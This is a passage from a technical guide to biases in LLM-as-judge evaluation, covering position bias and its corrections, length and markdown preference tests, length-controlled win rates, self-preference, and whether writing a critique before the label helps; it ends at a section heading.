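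A simple model of the judge shows why close pairs flip more often. Suppose the judge gives a small bonus to whichever response comes first. If one response is better by more than the bonus, it wins in both orders. If the difference is smaller, whichever response comes first wins, so swapping the order flips the verdict.

The results mostly support Brocai and Becker's argument that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. Across 12 combinations of judge and corpus, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. Consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant with so few data points. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of the CLEAR pairs but ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%.

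These rankings covered texts that varied widely in quality, and each text appeared in many comparisons. A developer who compares two similar versions of a chat model mostly has close pairs, where the order can decide which response wins. So the low bias that Soumik found on identical responses is not a good reason to skip the swap test. The test should use the kind of pairs that the judge will label, and its results should be broken down by how close the responses are if an independent measure of closeness is available.

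### Random order

The correction that needs the fewest judge calls is to pick the order at random for each pair and run the judge once. On average, position then favors neither system. In the worked example, X's expected win rate is 55%, the same as when the judge is run in both orders, with half as many calls.

Randomizing the order adds some noise. X wins 40 pairs regardless of order, and the other 30 depend on which order is drawn. Its number of wins therefore varies around 55 with a standard deviation of about 2.7, even if the judge is perfectly repeatable. This hardly matters over thousands of pairs, but over 100 it could hide a small difference between two systems.

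Random order doesn't make any individual label more reliable. If the developer trains a model on the 100 labels, 30 of them still depend on which response came first, and the developer can't tell from the data which ones. These labels would do more harm with a fixed order. If X's responses had always come first, the bias would have taught the new model to imitate X's style.

### Ties when the verdicts disagree

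A developer can run the judge in both orders, keep the label when the two verdicts agree, and record a tie when they don't. This doubles the number of calls. The method works well for training data because the developer can discard the ties. In the worked example, discarding them leaves 70 of the 100 pairs.

The rule doesn't change the win rate if each tie counts as half a win. X gets 40 + 15 = 55%, the same as its average over the two orders. If the developer leaves the ties out, X gets 40/70, or 57%, because X did better on the pairs where the judge was consistent.

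The tie rule can make a judge look worse on a test set. Every LLMBar pair has a correct winner, and Soumik counts a tie as wrong, so the judge gets no credit for a pair if its verdict changes with the order of the responses. Suppose a judge is consistent on 80 of 100 pairs and right on 70 of those. On the other 20, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. With one run per pair, it gets about 10 of those 20 right by luck, for an accuracy of about 80%. With the tie rule, it gets none of them right, and its accuracy falls to 70%.

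The judge's ability is unchanged. It just no longer gets credit for lucky guesses, and it would still score 80% if ties counted as half right. On MT-Bench, people sometimes call two responses equal, so the new ties can match the gold label. In Soumik's tests on that benchmark, the same rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

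A judge can pick the same response in both orders and still be wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response passes the swap test on every pair where the lengths differ.

### Averaging the probabilities

The tie rule gives a near-certain verdict and a near-even one the same weight. If the developer can read the judge's probabilities, they can average the probabilities over the two orders instead. For example, if the judge gives X a probability of 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when X comes second, the labels differ, so the tie rule gives a tie. The average is 0.6, so X wins narrowly under averaging.

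This also takes two calls per pair, but it makes better use of them, as the RewardBench results in the previous section showed.

Averaging fails when the probabilities carry no information about which response is better. If the judge gives the first slot 0.99 in both orders, X's average is 0.5 and the pair is still a tie. If the judge is overconfident in one order and cautious in the other, its verdict in the overconfident order decides the winner. Some providers don't return token probabilities, so the developer would have to estimate them from repeated runs.

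An average near 0.5 can occur because the judge gave 0.5 in both orders, but the judge may instead have been certain each time that the response in the first slot was better. A developer who stores only the average can't tell indifference from strong position bias, so it is worth keeping the score from each order.

### Fitting a bias term

With many comparisons from the same judge, a developer can estimate its position bias and subtract it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength score and predicts each result from the difference between two scores. Their version adds a term for the order:

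logit(p) = sᵢ − sⱼ + a·b

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers i to j, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds. The scores of the two competitors are sᵢ and sⱼ. The judge's position bias is b, which is positive if the judge prefers the first slot. The variable a is +1 if i comes first and −1 if i comes second.

The worked example gives one equation for each order. X won 62% when it came first and 48% when it came second, so

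sₓ − sᵧ + b = logit(0.62) = 0.49

sₓ − sᵧ − b = logit(0.48) = −0.08

Half the sum gives a difference in strength of about 0.20, so X would win 55% of the time without position bias. Half the difference gives b ≈ 0.28, so if the two systems were equally strong, the one shown first would win 57% of the time.

The same calculation works for a single pair if the judge's probabilities are available. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, and the corrected probability for X is 0.66. Averaging the probabilities gave 0.60. The two methods always give the same winner for a pair, but the strength of the preference can differ.

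This difference matters for rankings because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a position-biased judge's averaged probabilities generally don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, even when its underlying preferences do. Suppose three systems have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge has b = 2. The averaged probability that the better system wins is 61% for each adjacent pair. Under a Bradley-Terry model, that would imply that the best system beats the worst 71% of the time, but the averaged probability for that pair is 74%. The error is modest here even though the bias is strong, so averaging is probably good enough for most rankings.

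The main advantage of a fitted term is that the developer doesn't have to run every pair in both orders. The comparisons only need to contain enough information to separate the bias from the scores. If they link all the systems, running one pair in both orders is enough in principle, and so is a loop of three comparisons. When A comes first against B, B against C, and C against A, the score differences add up to zero and the three log-odds add up to 3b.

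A common leaderboard design, in which every system is compared only with a fixed baseline that always comes first, fails this condition because it has no loops and no swapped pairs. The statistical model can't separate the baseline's strength from the effect of its position. Under this model, position bias doesn't change the ranking of the other systems, but it does change their win rates against the baseline.

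Ties require one more parameter. Ai and colleagues use a version in which the three outcomes have probabilities proportional to

first wins: v₁e^δ

second wins: v₂

tie: ν√(v₁v₂e^δ)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the strengths of the two competitors, δ is the order effect, and ν is the judge's tendency to declare ties. Dividing the three values by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without the tie outcome, this is the same model as before, with δ in place of b and each score equal to the logarithm of v.

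Zhang and colleagues fit a similar term for the judges in *BayesJudge*, together with the reliability of each human rater. Their estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. They define the term differently, so these values have to be doubled to compare them with b. The doubled values imply that, when two summaries are equally good and the judge picks a winner, Haiku picks the second one about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 76% and DeepSeek about 55%.

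The method may underestimate the bias of strongly biased judges. In a simulation with a known bias of 2.0, it estimated 1.40, which is 30% too low, though the paper presents this as accurate recovery. The underestimate may come from the method's starting assumption that biases are probably near zero.

A more basic weakness is that b is a constant, so it shifts every comparison by the same amount. The results from Brocai and Becker suggest that real judges' position bias varies by task. GPT-5.4-mini would need a positive b for school texts and a negative one for essays. A single value fitted to both would correct neither, and might make the bias worse on one of them. A developer who uses a fitted term should estimate it separately for each type of task, then check on fresh pairs that the corrected results no longer depend on the order.

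### Repeating a comparison and stopping early

If a judge's verdicts vary between runs, the developer can repeat a comparison and take the majority. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 least stable pairs, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

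These figures measure how quickly the majority settles, not how often it is correct. If the responses always appear in the same order, more runs only make the developer more certain of a biased verdict. Repeats are useful only if the judge's output varies, and at temperature 0 most will give the same answer. The developer should split repeats evenly between the two orders.

Many pairs don't need the full number of runs. If the developer plans 11 runs and there are no ties, they can stop as soon as one response has six wins, because the remaining runs can't change the majority. For a pair where 96% of runs agree, this takes a little over six runs on average. Yagubyan suggests starting with 5 to 10 runs for every pair and using 20 to 50 only for those that remain unclear.

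An odd number of runs, though, can't be split evenly between the two orders. If a judge always picks the first slot, and X comes first in six of 11 runs, X wins 6 to 5 only because of the schedule. Ten runs, five in each order, would give a 5 to 5 tie and reveal the problem. Stopping early can also leave the orders unbalanced, so it is safer to add runs in pairs, one in each order, and to record a tie if the result is still close at some fixed limit.

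Judging each pair once in each order, and continuing only if the verdicts disagree, takes fewer calls. In the worked example, 70 pairs would stop after two runs. If the other 30 continued to a total of eight runs each, the judge would need 380 calls instead of 800. The rule saves calls mainly on pairs with a clear winner. However, two runs can agree by chance, as they would half the time if the judge picked at random.

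Predicting which pairs will flip, and running only those in the second order, would save even more compute. *Will the Judge Flip?* trains a simple classifier to do this from the judge's internal activations during the first run. On JudgeBench, the classifier scored a pair that flipped higher than one that didn't 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B, but only 62% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, where chance is 50%. The gap between the judge's scores for the two verdicts is much easier to obtain, and it was smaller for the flipped pair 74% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. A small gap is therefore a useful warning for some judges but almost worthless for others. The classifier also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with commercial models behind an API.

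### Changing the prompt or the judge

PORTIA, a method from 2023, changes the judge's input, whereas the corrections above all adjust its output. It splits both responses into segments, matches segments with similar content, and shows them to the judge side by side, so that neither response comes first as a whole. This could plausibly work for two essays that cover the same points in a similar order. It is less suitable for code or a mathematical proof, where a segment may make no sense without the rest, or for two responses that take entirely different approaches.

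Developers can also train a judge to be consistent. J1 (Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning on pairs where the better response is known. The judge sees each pair in both orders and earns a consistency reward only if it chooses correctly in both. Rewarding agreement alone would be risky, because a judge could earn that reward by always choosing the longer response.

To train a judge to be consistent, the developer needs a model they can train and a large set of pairs with reliable gold labels. Most of the work comes before deployment, because a consistent judge needs only one call per pair. The training may not carry over to other kinds of text. For example, a judge trained on mathematics and general chat may still favor one position when it compares legal documents. The judge also learns any errors in the gold labels.

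Better agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge is consistent either, because it can match their choices more often and still change its verdict when the responses swap places. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on human choices between advertisement placements. When the advertisements were unlabelled, its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 55.8%, ahead of all eight larger judges. Even after a gain this large, a newly trained judge needs the same swap test as any other, on pairs left out of its training.

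## Testing for preference for length and formatting

A judge that picks the longer of two responses 78% of the time may not be biased toward length, because longer responses are often better and the people whose ratings it replaces may prefer them too.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had Vicuna-7B, a small open model, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, then had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers in both orders. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. But as they point out, the longer answers may have been more helpful. They also found that people favoured longer responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people compared conversations with an assistant.

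A better test is whether the judge makes more mistakes when the shorter response is the right one. Here are invented results for 100 pairs:

| Gold label | Pairs | Judge correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer response is better | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Shorter response is better | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| All pairs | 100 | 78 | 78% |

Length bias is the judge's accuracy when the longer response is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right, which is 40 percentage points here. The judge's overall accuracy is 78%, but its accuracy is only 50% when the shorter response is right. A perfect judge would pick the longer response on 70 of these pairs and have a length bias of zero. A judge that always picked the longer response would have an accuracy of 70% and a length bias of 100 points.

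By this measure, Saito and colleagues found a length bias of 32.8 points for GPT-4 and 42.8 points for GPT-3.5 on HH-RLHF. Both judges often chose the longer response when people had chosen the shorter one.

Mistakes in the gold labels can explain some of a gap like this. Suppose the longer response is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and a labeller gets one pair in five wrong, whichever response is longer. The labeller marks the longer response as better in 68 pairs and is right about 64 of them, but marks the shorter one as better in 32 pairs and is right about only 16. A perfect judge would agree with 94% of the labels that favour the longer response and 50% of those that favour the shorter one, so it would appear to have a length bias of 44 points. HH-RLHF has only one human label per pair, so there is no way to catch such mistakes. Gold labels based on a verifiable answer largely avoid the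 problem.

The measure also doesn't account for how much longer one response is. A judge could be fair when the lengths are close and badly biased when one response is three times as long, or the reverse. Saito and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the measure together with a plot of the judge's agreement with people against the difference in length.

### Padding and truncation

A developer can also test for length bias by changing the length of a response without changing its content. For example, the correct reply to the bread question is "Cold makes the starch in the bread recrystallise faster, which firms up the crumb." A padded version might read: "When you put bread in the fridge, the cold in there has an effect on the starch in the bread, making it recrystallise at a faster rate, and this in turn firms up the crumb." The padded version adds no information, so a judge that reliably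 prefers it has a length bias.

A fair test for length preference needs subtle padding, because a judge can easily spot obvious repetition and still favour answers that are too long. Zheng and colleagues padded lists by repeating items. According to Saito and colleagues, this fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10% of the time. GPT-4 still had a gap of 32.8 points on real conversations.

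A padding test can't distinguish a careful judge from one that always picks the shorter response. The developer needs a second test, in which the judge compares a complete answer with a truncated copy of it. The longer response is better in this pair, so the judge should pick it.

Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, which found almost no position bias on identical responses, includes both tests. It compares nine strategies on five judges: a plain prompt as the baseline, swapping the order of the responses, a scoring rubric, a critique before the label, a vote over three runs of one model, a vote across model families, a reference answer, and two combinations of these. It uses 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar and 375 that Soumik built to isolate particular biases. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so all five judges are now old models.

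For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions and then expanded them without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers at a sentence boundary, leaving about 40% of their length. A third test compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that chat models use for headings, bullet points and bold text. The table gives the results with the plain prompt.

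| Judge | Padding: preference for longer | Truncation: accuracy | Formatting: preference for markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Each preference score is the share of pairs where the judge picked the longer (or markdown) version minus the share where it picked the other, with ties allowed. A score of +0.44 could mean that Llama picked the longer response on 72% of pairs and the shorter on 28%.

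The paper's list of main claims contradicts the results in the table. The list still includes the claim that every judge prefers the shorter response, apparently because an earlier version treated the response in the first slot as the longer one. The values in the table come from the corrected analysis, which compares the responses' actual lengths.

Soumik concludes that Claude Sonnet 4 has the opposite bias to the Gemini and Llama judges. But with only 50 pairs, a judge with no preference could easily score −0.12 by chance. The evidence that Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favour longer responses is much stronger.

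Position bias could have inflated the positive scores, because the longer response came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. A judge that always picked the first response would score +0.36. But the preference for length remained under a combined strategy that ran each pair in both orders, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.32 and Llama scored +0.56.

A bigger worry is that the long versions may have been better, since some readers may have found the extra elaboration useful. Soumik had people check the formatting pairs but not the padding pairs. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was actually shorter than the original.

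In the combined strategy, the judge gives rubric scores and a critique for each pair in both orders, and a tie is recorded if the verdicts disagree. On MT-Bench, this raised agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the paper's regression, three improvements remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons: these two and the one from asking Claude for a critique alone. Elsewhere the paper reports only two, which matches the number from a simpler paired test.

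The same combined strategy increased the preference for padded responses in four of the five judges. GPT-4o's preference rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. A developer who chose a prompt only by how well it agreed with people could make the length bias worse without noticing.

### Formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, the preference for markdown was the largest bias for every judge except Llama, whose preference for length was slightly stronger. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position can't explain the result.

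The preference for markdown varied a lot by topic. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude had no net preference and GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. Some of the preference for markdown may be justified, because headings and bullet points can make a technical answer easier to follow.

To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's 73% understates its preference for markdown, because it called most of the other pairs ties and picked prose on only 3%. If ties count as half, Llama's rate is 85% and GPT-4o's is 57%, the same as the human readers'.

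This is a very small check, and one of the two readers was the paper's author. The readers saw the markdown rendered as headings and bold text, whereas a language model reads the asterisks and hash signs. Soumik excluded a third reader who chose the first response on all 30 pairs.

A judge could pick the markdown version 97% of the time even if its preference for formatting is no stronger than people's. If 57% of readers preferred markdown for each pair, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would pick markdown every time. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is consistent with weak and varied preferences. The win rate is distorted just as much either way, since a model could gain 40 points from formatting that readers barely care about.

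Soumik recommends converting both responses to the same format before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Converting them is more reliable, but it removes structure that a reader may need, such as a table or a code block. It also hides a fault when a user asked for plain text and a model returned bullet points.

### Correct information and wrong verdicts

Length and polish mislead judges most when the worse response is the longer or more polished one, as in the adversarial part of LLMBar. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 50 open judges on these pairs in both orders and averaged the results. The verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, although the median judge scored 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs.

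Mukherjee and Sitaram then looked for the right answer in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model reads a text. They recorded the activations just before the judge gave its label and trained a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict the human label from them. Training the probe doesn't change the judge. On pairs left out of its training, the probe was right 84.6% of the time.

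The gap between 45.6% and 84.6% overstates the judges' understanding. The wrong response in these pairs is usually the longer one, so a rule that always picks the shorter response scores 79.9%. The probe could have scored well just by learning that rule.

To rule this out, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the part of the activations predictable from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and trained the probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%. When they shuffled the human labels before training, it scored 50.7%, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores when the labels are uninformative. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4%, while the judges' verdicts scored 48.2%.

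The 68.6% figure is therefore the better estimate of what the activations contain beyond length and formatting. But the controls cover only the nine features that Mukherjee and Sitaram measured, so a probe could still pick up on other differences in style.

The result also doesn't show that the judges worked out the right answer and then gave a different one. Mukherjee and Sitaram stress that a probe can find a pattern that the model never uses. The probe also had an advantage over the verdicts because it was trained on human labels for the same kind of pair. In a smaller comparison with four judges and 256 labels, the probe scored 77.4% on LLMBar, while the judges scored 88.1% after light fine-tuning on the same labels.

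Another of their experiments suggests that removing length bias isn't enough to make a judge accurate. They found a direction in the judges' activations that tracks length and removed it while the judges were running. A measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with the human labels stayed the same.

Like the classifier that predicts flips, a probe won't work with most commercial judges, and it needs labels from the kind of data the judge will see. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on seven test sets and applied it to an eighth, it beat the judges' own verdicts in only one of eight cases. They also use probes to flag doubtful verdicts and to label training data.

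They trained a classifier on only the lengths of the two responses and measured how well it predicted the human labels in each test set. This is their simplest tool, and it may be the most useful one for testing a judge. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with the average accuracy of the 50 judges.

| Test set | Length alone | Judges' verdicts, both orders averaged | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
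| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |

On the RewardBench 2 pairs in the study, a program that looked only at response length would have beaten the average judge by almost 28 points. A judge fine-tuned on such data could score well by learning which lengths tend to win. The probes gained the most on the test sets where length predicted the label well, and almost nothing on JudgeBench. A developer can take a few minutes to check how well length predicts a test set's labels before spending money on a judge.

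### Length-controlled win rates

When a developer can't replace a judge that has a length bias, a statistical correction can adjust the win rates afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Before the correction, a model could rank higher on the leaderboard just by writing longer responses. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard responses when prompted to be concise, and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

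The method fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

logit(p) = m + φ·tanh(d / s) + g

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's response to the baseline's, and m is the model's overall advantage. The variable d is the length difference, and s is its standard deviation across the instructions. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length for this model. The last term, g, accounts for some instructions being harder than others.

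Because of the tanh function, each further increase in length adds less. The function gives 0.76 when a response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the developer sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. For example, suppose a model has m = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, and its response is one standard deviation longer on an instruction where g is zero. The regression predicts −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.21, or a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term it predicts −0.4, or 40%, so the model is favored only because its response is longer.

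The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. The baseline model's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. An older version of GPT-4, whose responses were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but with so few models the improvement wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

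### The objection that length can be deserved

The regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of something useful that made the responses longer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran Chatbot Arena, gives the example of a reasoning question where explaining the steps makes the response both longer and better. If a model wins more often when it shows its working, the regression attributes part of that advantage to length, and setting the length term to zero removes that part.

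*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a response's appeal into qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and the amount of information, which grows with length. A judge that rewards information will therefore look biased towards length, and a correction that assumes equal lengths removes the preference for information along with any preference for length itself.

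The same flaw can inflate a model's length-corrected win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The full set won 3.7% of comparisons. Because the short responses lost and the responses of normal length won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

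They reduced the problem by penalising large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length. The win rate of the truncated responses fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the true figure. They report that the penalty made almost no difference to ordinary models.

A simpler alternative is to calculate the win rate separately for the instructions where the model's response is longer and those where it is shorter, then average the two. This did worse on every measure tested. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, and truncation raised the win rate by 40.8 points. If a model's responses are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the few that aren't get half the weight in the average.

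The high correlation with Chatbot Arena is some evidence that the correction doesn't remove too much. Arena voters see whole responses and are free to prefer long ones. If length control had mostly removed deserved credit, the corrected ranking should have moved further from theirs. But a correlation across 38 models can't show whether the correction is fair to any particular model, so it makes sense to publish win rates both with and without it.

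### Controlling for style as well

LMSYS applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model, and LMSYS added four terms to it, one each for response length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each term uses the difference between the two responses' values divided by the sum of those values, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500.

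Length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer responses tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini dropped from sixth to eleventh place and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

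A developer shouldn't use these coefficients to correct a model judge, because they describe human voters, for whom formatting mattered little after controlling for length. Most of the judges in Soumik's tests strongly preferred markdown even when the content was the same, so a correction based on human votes would probably leave most of the judges' formatting bias in place.

Human votes can also show how much preference for length is normal. If people have labelled some of the same pairs, the developer can fit the regression once to their labels and once to the judge's, then remove only the difference between the two length coefficients. For example, if the length coefficient is 0.60 for the judge and 0.25 for people, the developer would subtract 0.35 and leave 0.25. The corrected judgments still favour longer responses as much as people do, whether or not those responses deserve it.

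Later work extends these corrections to other features and to reward models. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and emotional tone to the Chatbot Arena controls. Arena's developers caution that a positive tone may go along with better answers, the same objection that was made about length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the average reward for responses of similar length and subtracts it, which improved 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench.

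These corrections all adjust a ranking or a score. They don't correct the bias in a pairwise judge's individual labels, so a developer who trains a model on those labels still passes that bias on to the model.

Telling the judge to ignore length changes the labels directly and takes no extra work, but it doesn't help much. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested six judges on four test sets with a prompt that told them to ignore length and position. Average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 61.7%. Averaging over the two response orders without the new instruction gave 60.0%, so much of that gain may have come from less position bias. On the two test sets where length predicted the label best, the probe was still 17 points more accurate than the judges with the new prompt.

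### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own responses or those of a related model. This is hard to measure, because a strong model's responses may really be better. Dubois and colleagues had three judges evaluate the same models against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large gave its own responses a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. Part of the difference is that Mistral Large gave every model a higher win rate than the other judges did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that their open judges preferred their own responses 55.3% of the time, and that larger judges did so more. A bias of that size could decide a close comparison between two models, so it is safer to use a judge from a different family than either.

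## Asking for a critique before the label: accuracy and cost

A judge that answers with a single letter has to pick the winner before writing anything about either response. If it writes a critique first, it can work through a calculation or identify an instruction that a response didn't follow, but the extra text costs money and takes time.

### Four output formats

A judge comparing the two replies to the bread question could give its answer in any of these formats:

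| Format | What the judge writes |
| --- | --- |
| Label-only | A |
| Label then critique | A. The first reply gives the right cause in one sentence. The second blames dry air and breaks the limit. |
| Critique then label | The first reply gives the right cause in one sentence. The second blames dry air and breaks the limit. A. |
| Critique then score | Shown only the first reply: "Right cause, one sentence. 9." Shown only the second: "Wrong cause, three sentences. 3." |

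The second and third formats contain the same words and cost the same, but the critique can affect the label only in the third. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. If a judge writes "A" and then describes a mistake in the first reply while explaining its choice, the label is still A.

With c for the critique, the two orders look like this:

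label then critique: P(A | x, a, b), then P(c | x, a, b, A)

critique then label: P(c | x, a, b), then P(A | x, a, b, c)

The probability of the label depends on c only in the second line. By the end of a critique, the judge's choice is usually obvious, so the probability of the label is often close to 0 or 1 and is a less informative measure of how close the decision was.

Asking for an explanation after the label can still change the label, because the judge reads that request before it answers. Chiang and Lee found signs of this in 2023, when they had ChatGPT score single texts. Its scores matched human ratings better when it also had to explain them, whether the explanation came before or after the score. A developer who wants to measure the effect of the critique itself should therefore compare asking for it before the label with asking for it after, not just with asking for a label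 alone.

### Field order and thinking mode

Many developers ask for the output as JSON, a format with named fields that a program can read easily. The order of the fields then determines whether the critique comes first:

`{"winner": "A", "reason": "The second reply blames dry air."}`

`{"reason": "The second reply blames dry air.", "winner": "A"}`

A program that looks up the "winner" field gets the same result whether the critique comes before or after it, so the parsed data doesn't show that the judge chose before it explained. Developers can make this mistake without noticing, because some tools sort fields alphabetically, which puts "choice" before "critique" even if the developer listed "critique" first. The safest check is to read the model's raw output, since the parsed object may not preserve the order.

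Field order matters less in thinking mode, where the model produces a reasoning trace before the answer. The label can then depend on the trace even if "winner" is the first field, and the visible critique may only restate a decision the model has already made.

Critiques and thinking mode are easy to confuse because both put text before the label. The developer's prompt determines what a critique covers, and the critique is part of the answer. A reasoning trace is usually longer and may be partly hidden from the developer. It follows habits the model learned in training, often on mathematics and code. Most of the recent evidence is about thinking mode, so it doesn't show how much a short critique would help.

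### Training a judge to write critiques

Two approaches from 2024 train models to write before scoring. Critique-out-Loud reward models write a critique of a response, then give the response a numerical score that depends on the critique. Generative verifiers write out their reasoning about a solution, for example to a mathematics problem, then answer whether it is correct, and the probability of "yes" is the score. Both judge one response at a time.

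*When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao et al., 2025) directly compares formats for a pairwise judge. Its judge, TruthfulJudge, reads an image, a question about it and two answers, and picks the better answer. Many of the images are misleading, such as one where perspective makes a man look tiny, and some of the questions contain false premises.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads text and images, and trained it on about 7,100 human-labeled pairs. GPT-4o wrote a critique for each pair. They also trained the same model in other formats, including as a Bradley-Terry reward model, which scores each answer without writing anything. They tested all the versions on 812 other pairs.

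| Format | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label-only | 54.9% | 57.5% |
| Critique then label | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| Critique then score | 43.7% | 55.8% |
| Bradley-Terry score, no critique | 47.8% | 72.1% |

Before training, asking for a critique made no real difference. The 0.7-point gap from label-only judging was about six pairs out of 812, which could easily be chance. After training, the gap was 31 points, far too large to be chance.

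The critique version was trained on a written account of what was wrong with each answer, while the label-only version was trained on a single letter. Their training therefore differed in much more than output format. GPT-4o wrote the critiques after being shown the human label, the reference answer and the annotators' notes on errors, and it was instructed to write a critique that leads to the given label.

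The label-only result also looks suspiciously low. The Bradley-Terry model was trained on human choices without any critiques and reached 72.1%, so those choices contained much more information than the label-only judge used. The critique version beat the Bradley-Terry model by about 16 points.

Some of the advantage could also come from overlap between the training and test pairs. Each answer appeared in at least three comparisons, and Fang and colleagues report only that the split was nine to one. If they split the data by pair, the same image and answer could appear in both sets. The judge could then reuse a training critique's description of the image on a test pair. Training made eight passes over the data and ended with a very low error, so the judge may well have memorised many of the critiques.

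Critique then score did much worse than critique then label, probably because it is hard to keep separate scores consistent even after a critique. Explicit criteria don't necessarily solve this. When Yang and colleagues had lawyers score legal documents against detailed rubrics, documents of different quality got the same score on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

It isn't clear how far the TruthfulJudge result applies to text. With a misleading image, the label often depends on a single fact, such as the number of people in the picture, so a critique that states this fact correctly almost settles the label. Two letters of condolence rarely differ by a single fact, so an accurate critique of them may not settle which is better.

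Writing before answering doesn't always help, even with images. In the same paper, five chat models were 2.8 to 8.3 points less accurate on the visual questions when prompted to reason step by step. Four larger models, prompted to write a critique before the label when judging answer pairs, scored only 52.2% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) to 63.8% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). The result is good evidence for including critiques when training a judge, but weak evidence that adding "explain first" to an existing judge's prompt will improve it. In Soumik's tests, a critique alone significantly improved only one of five judges.

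### Thinking mode in small judges

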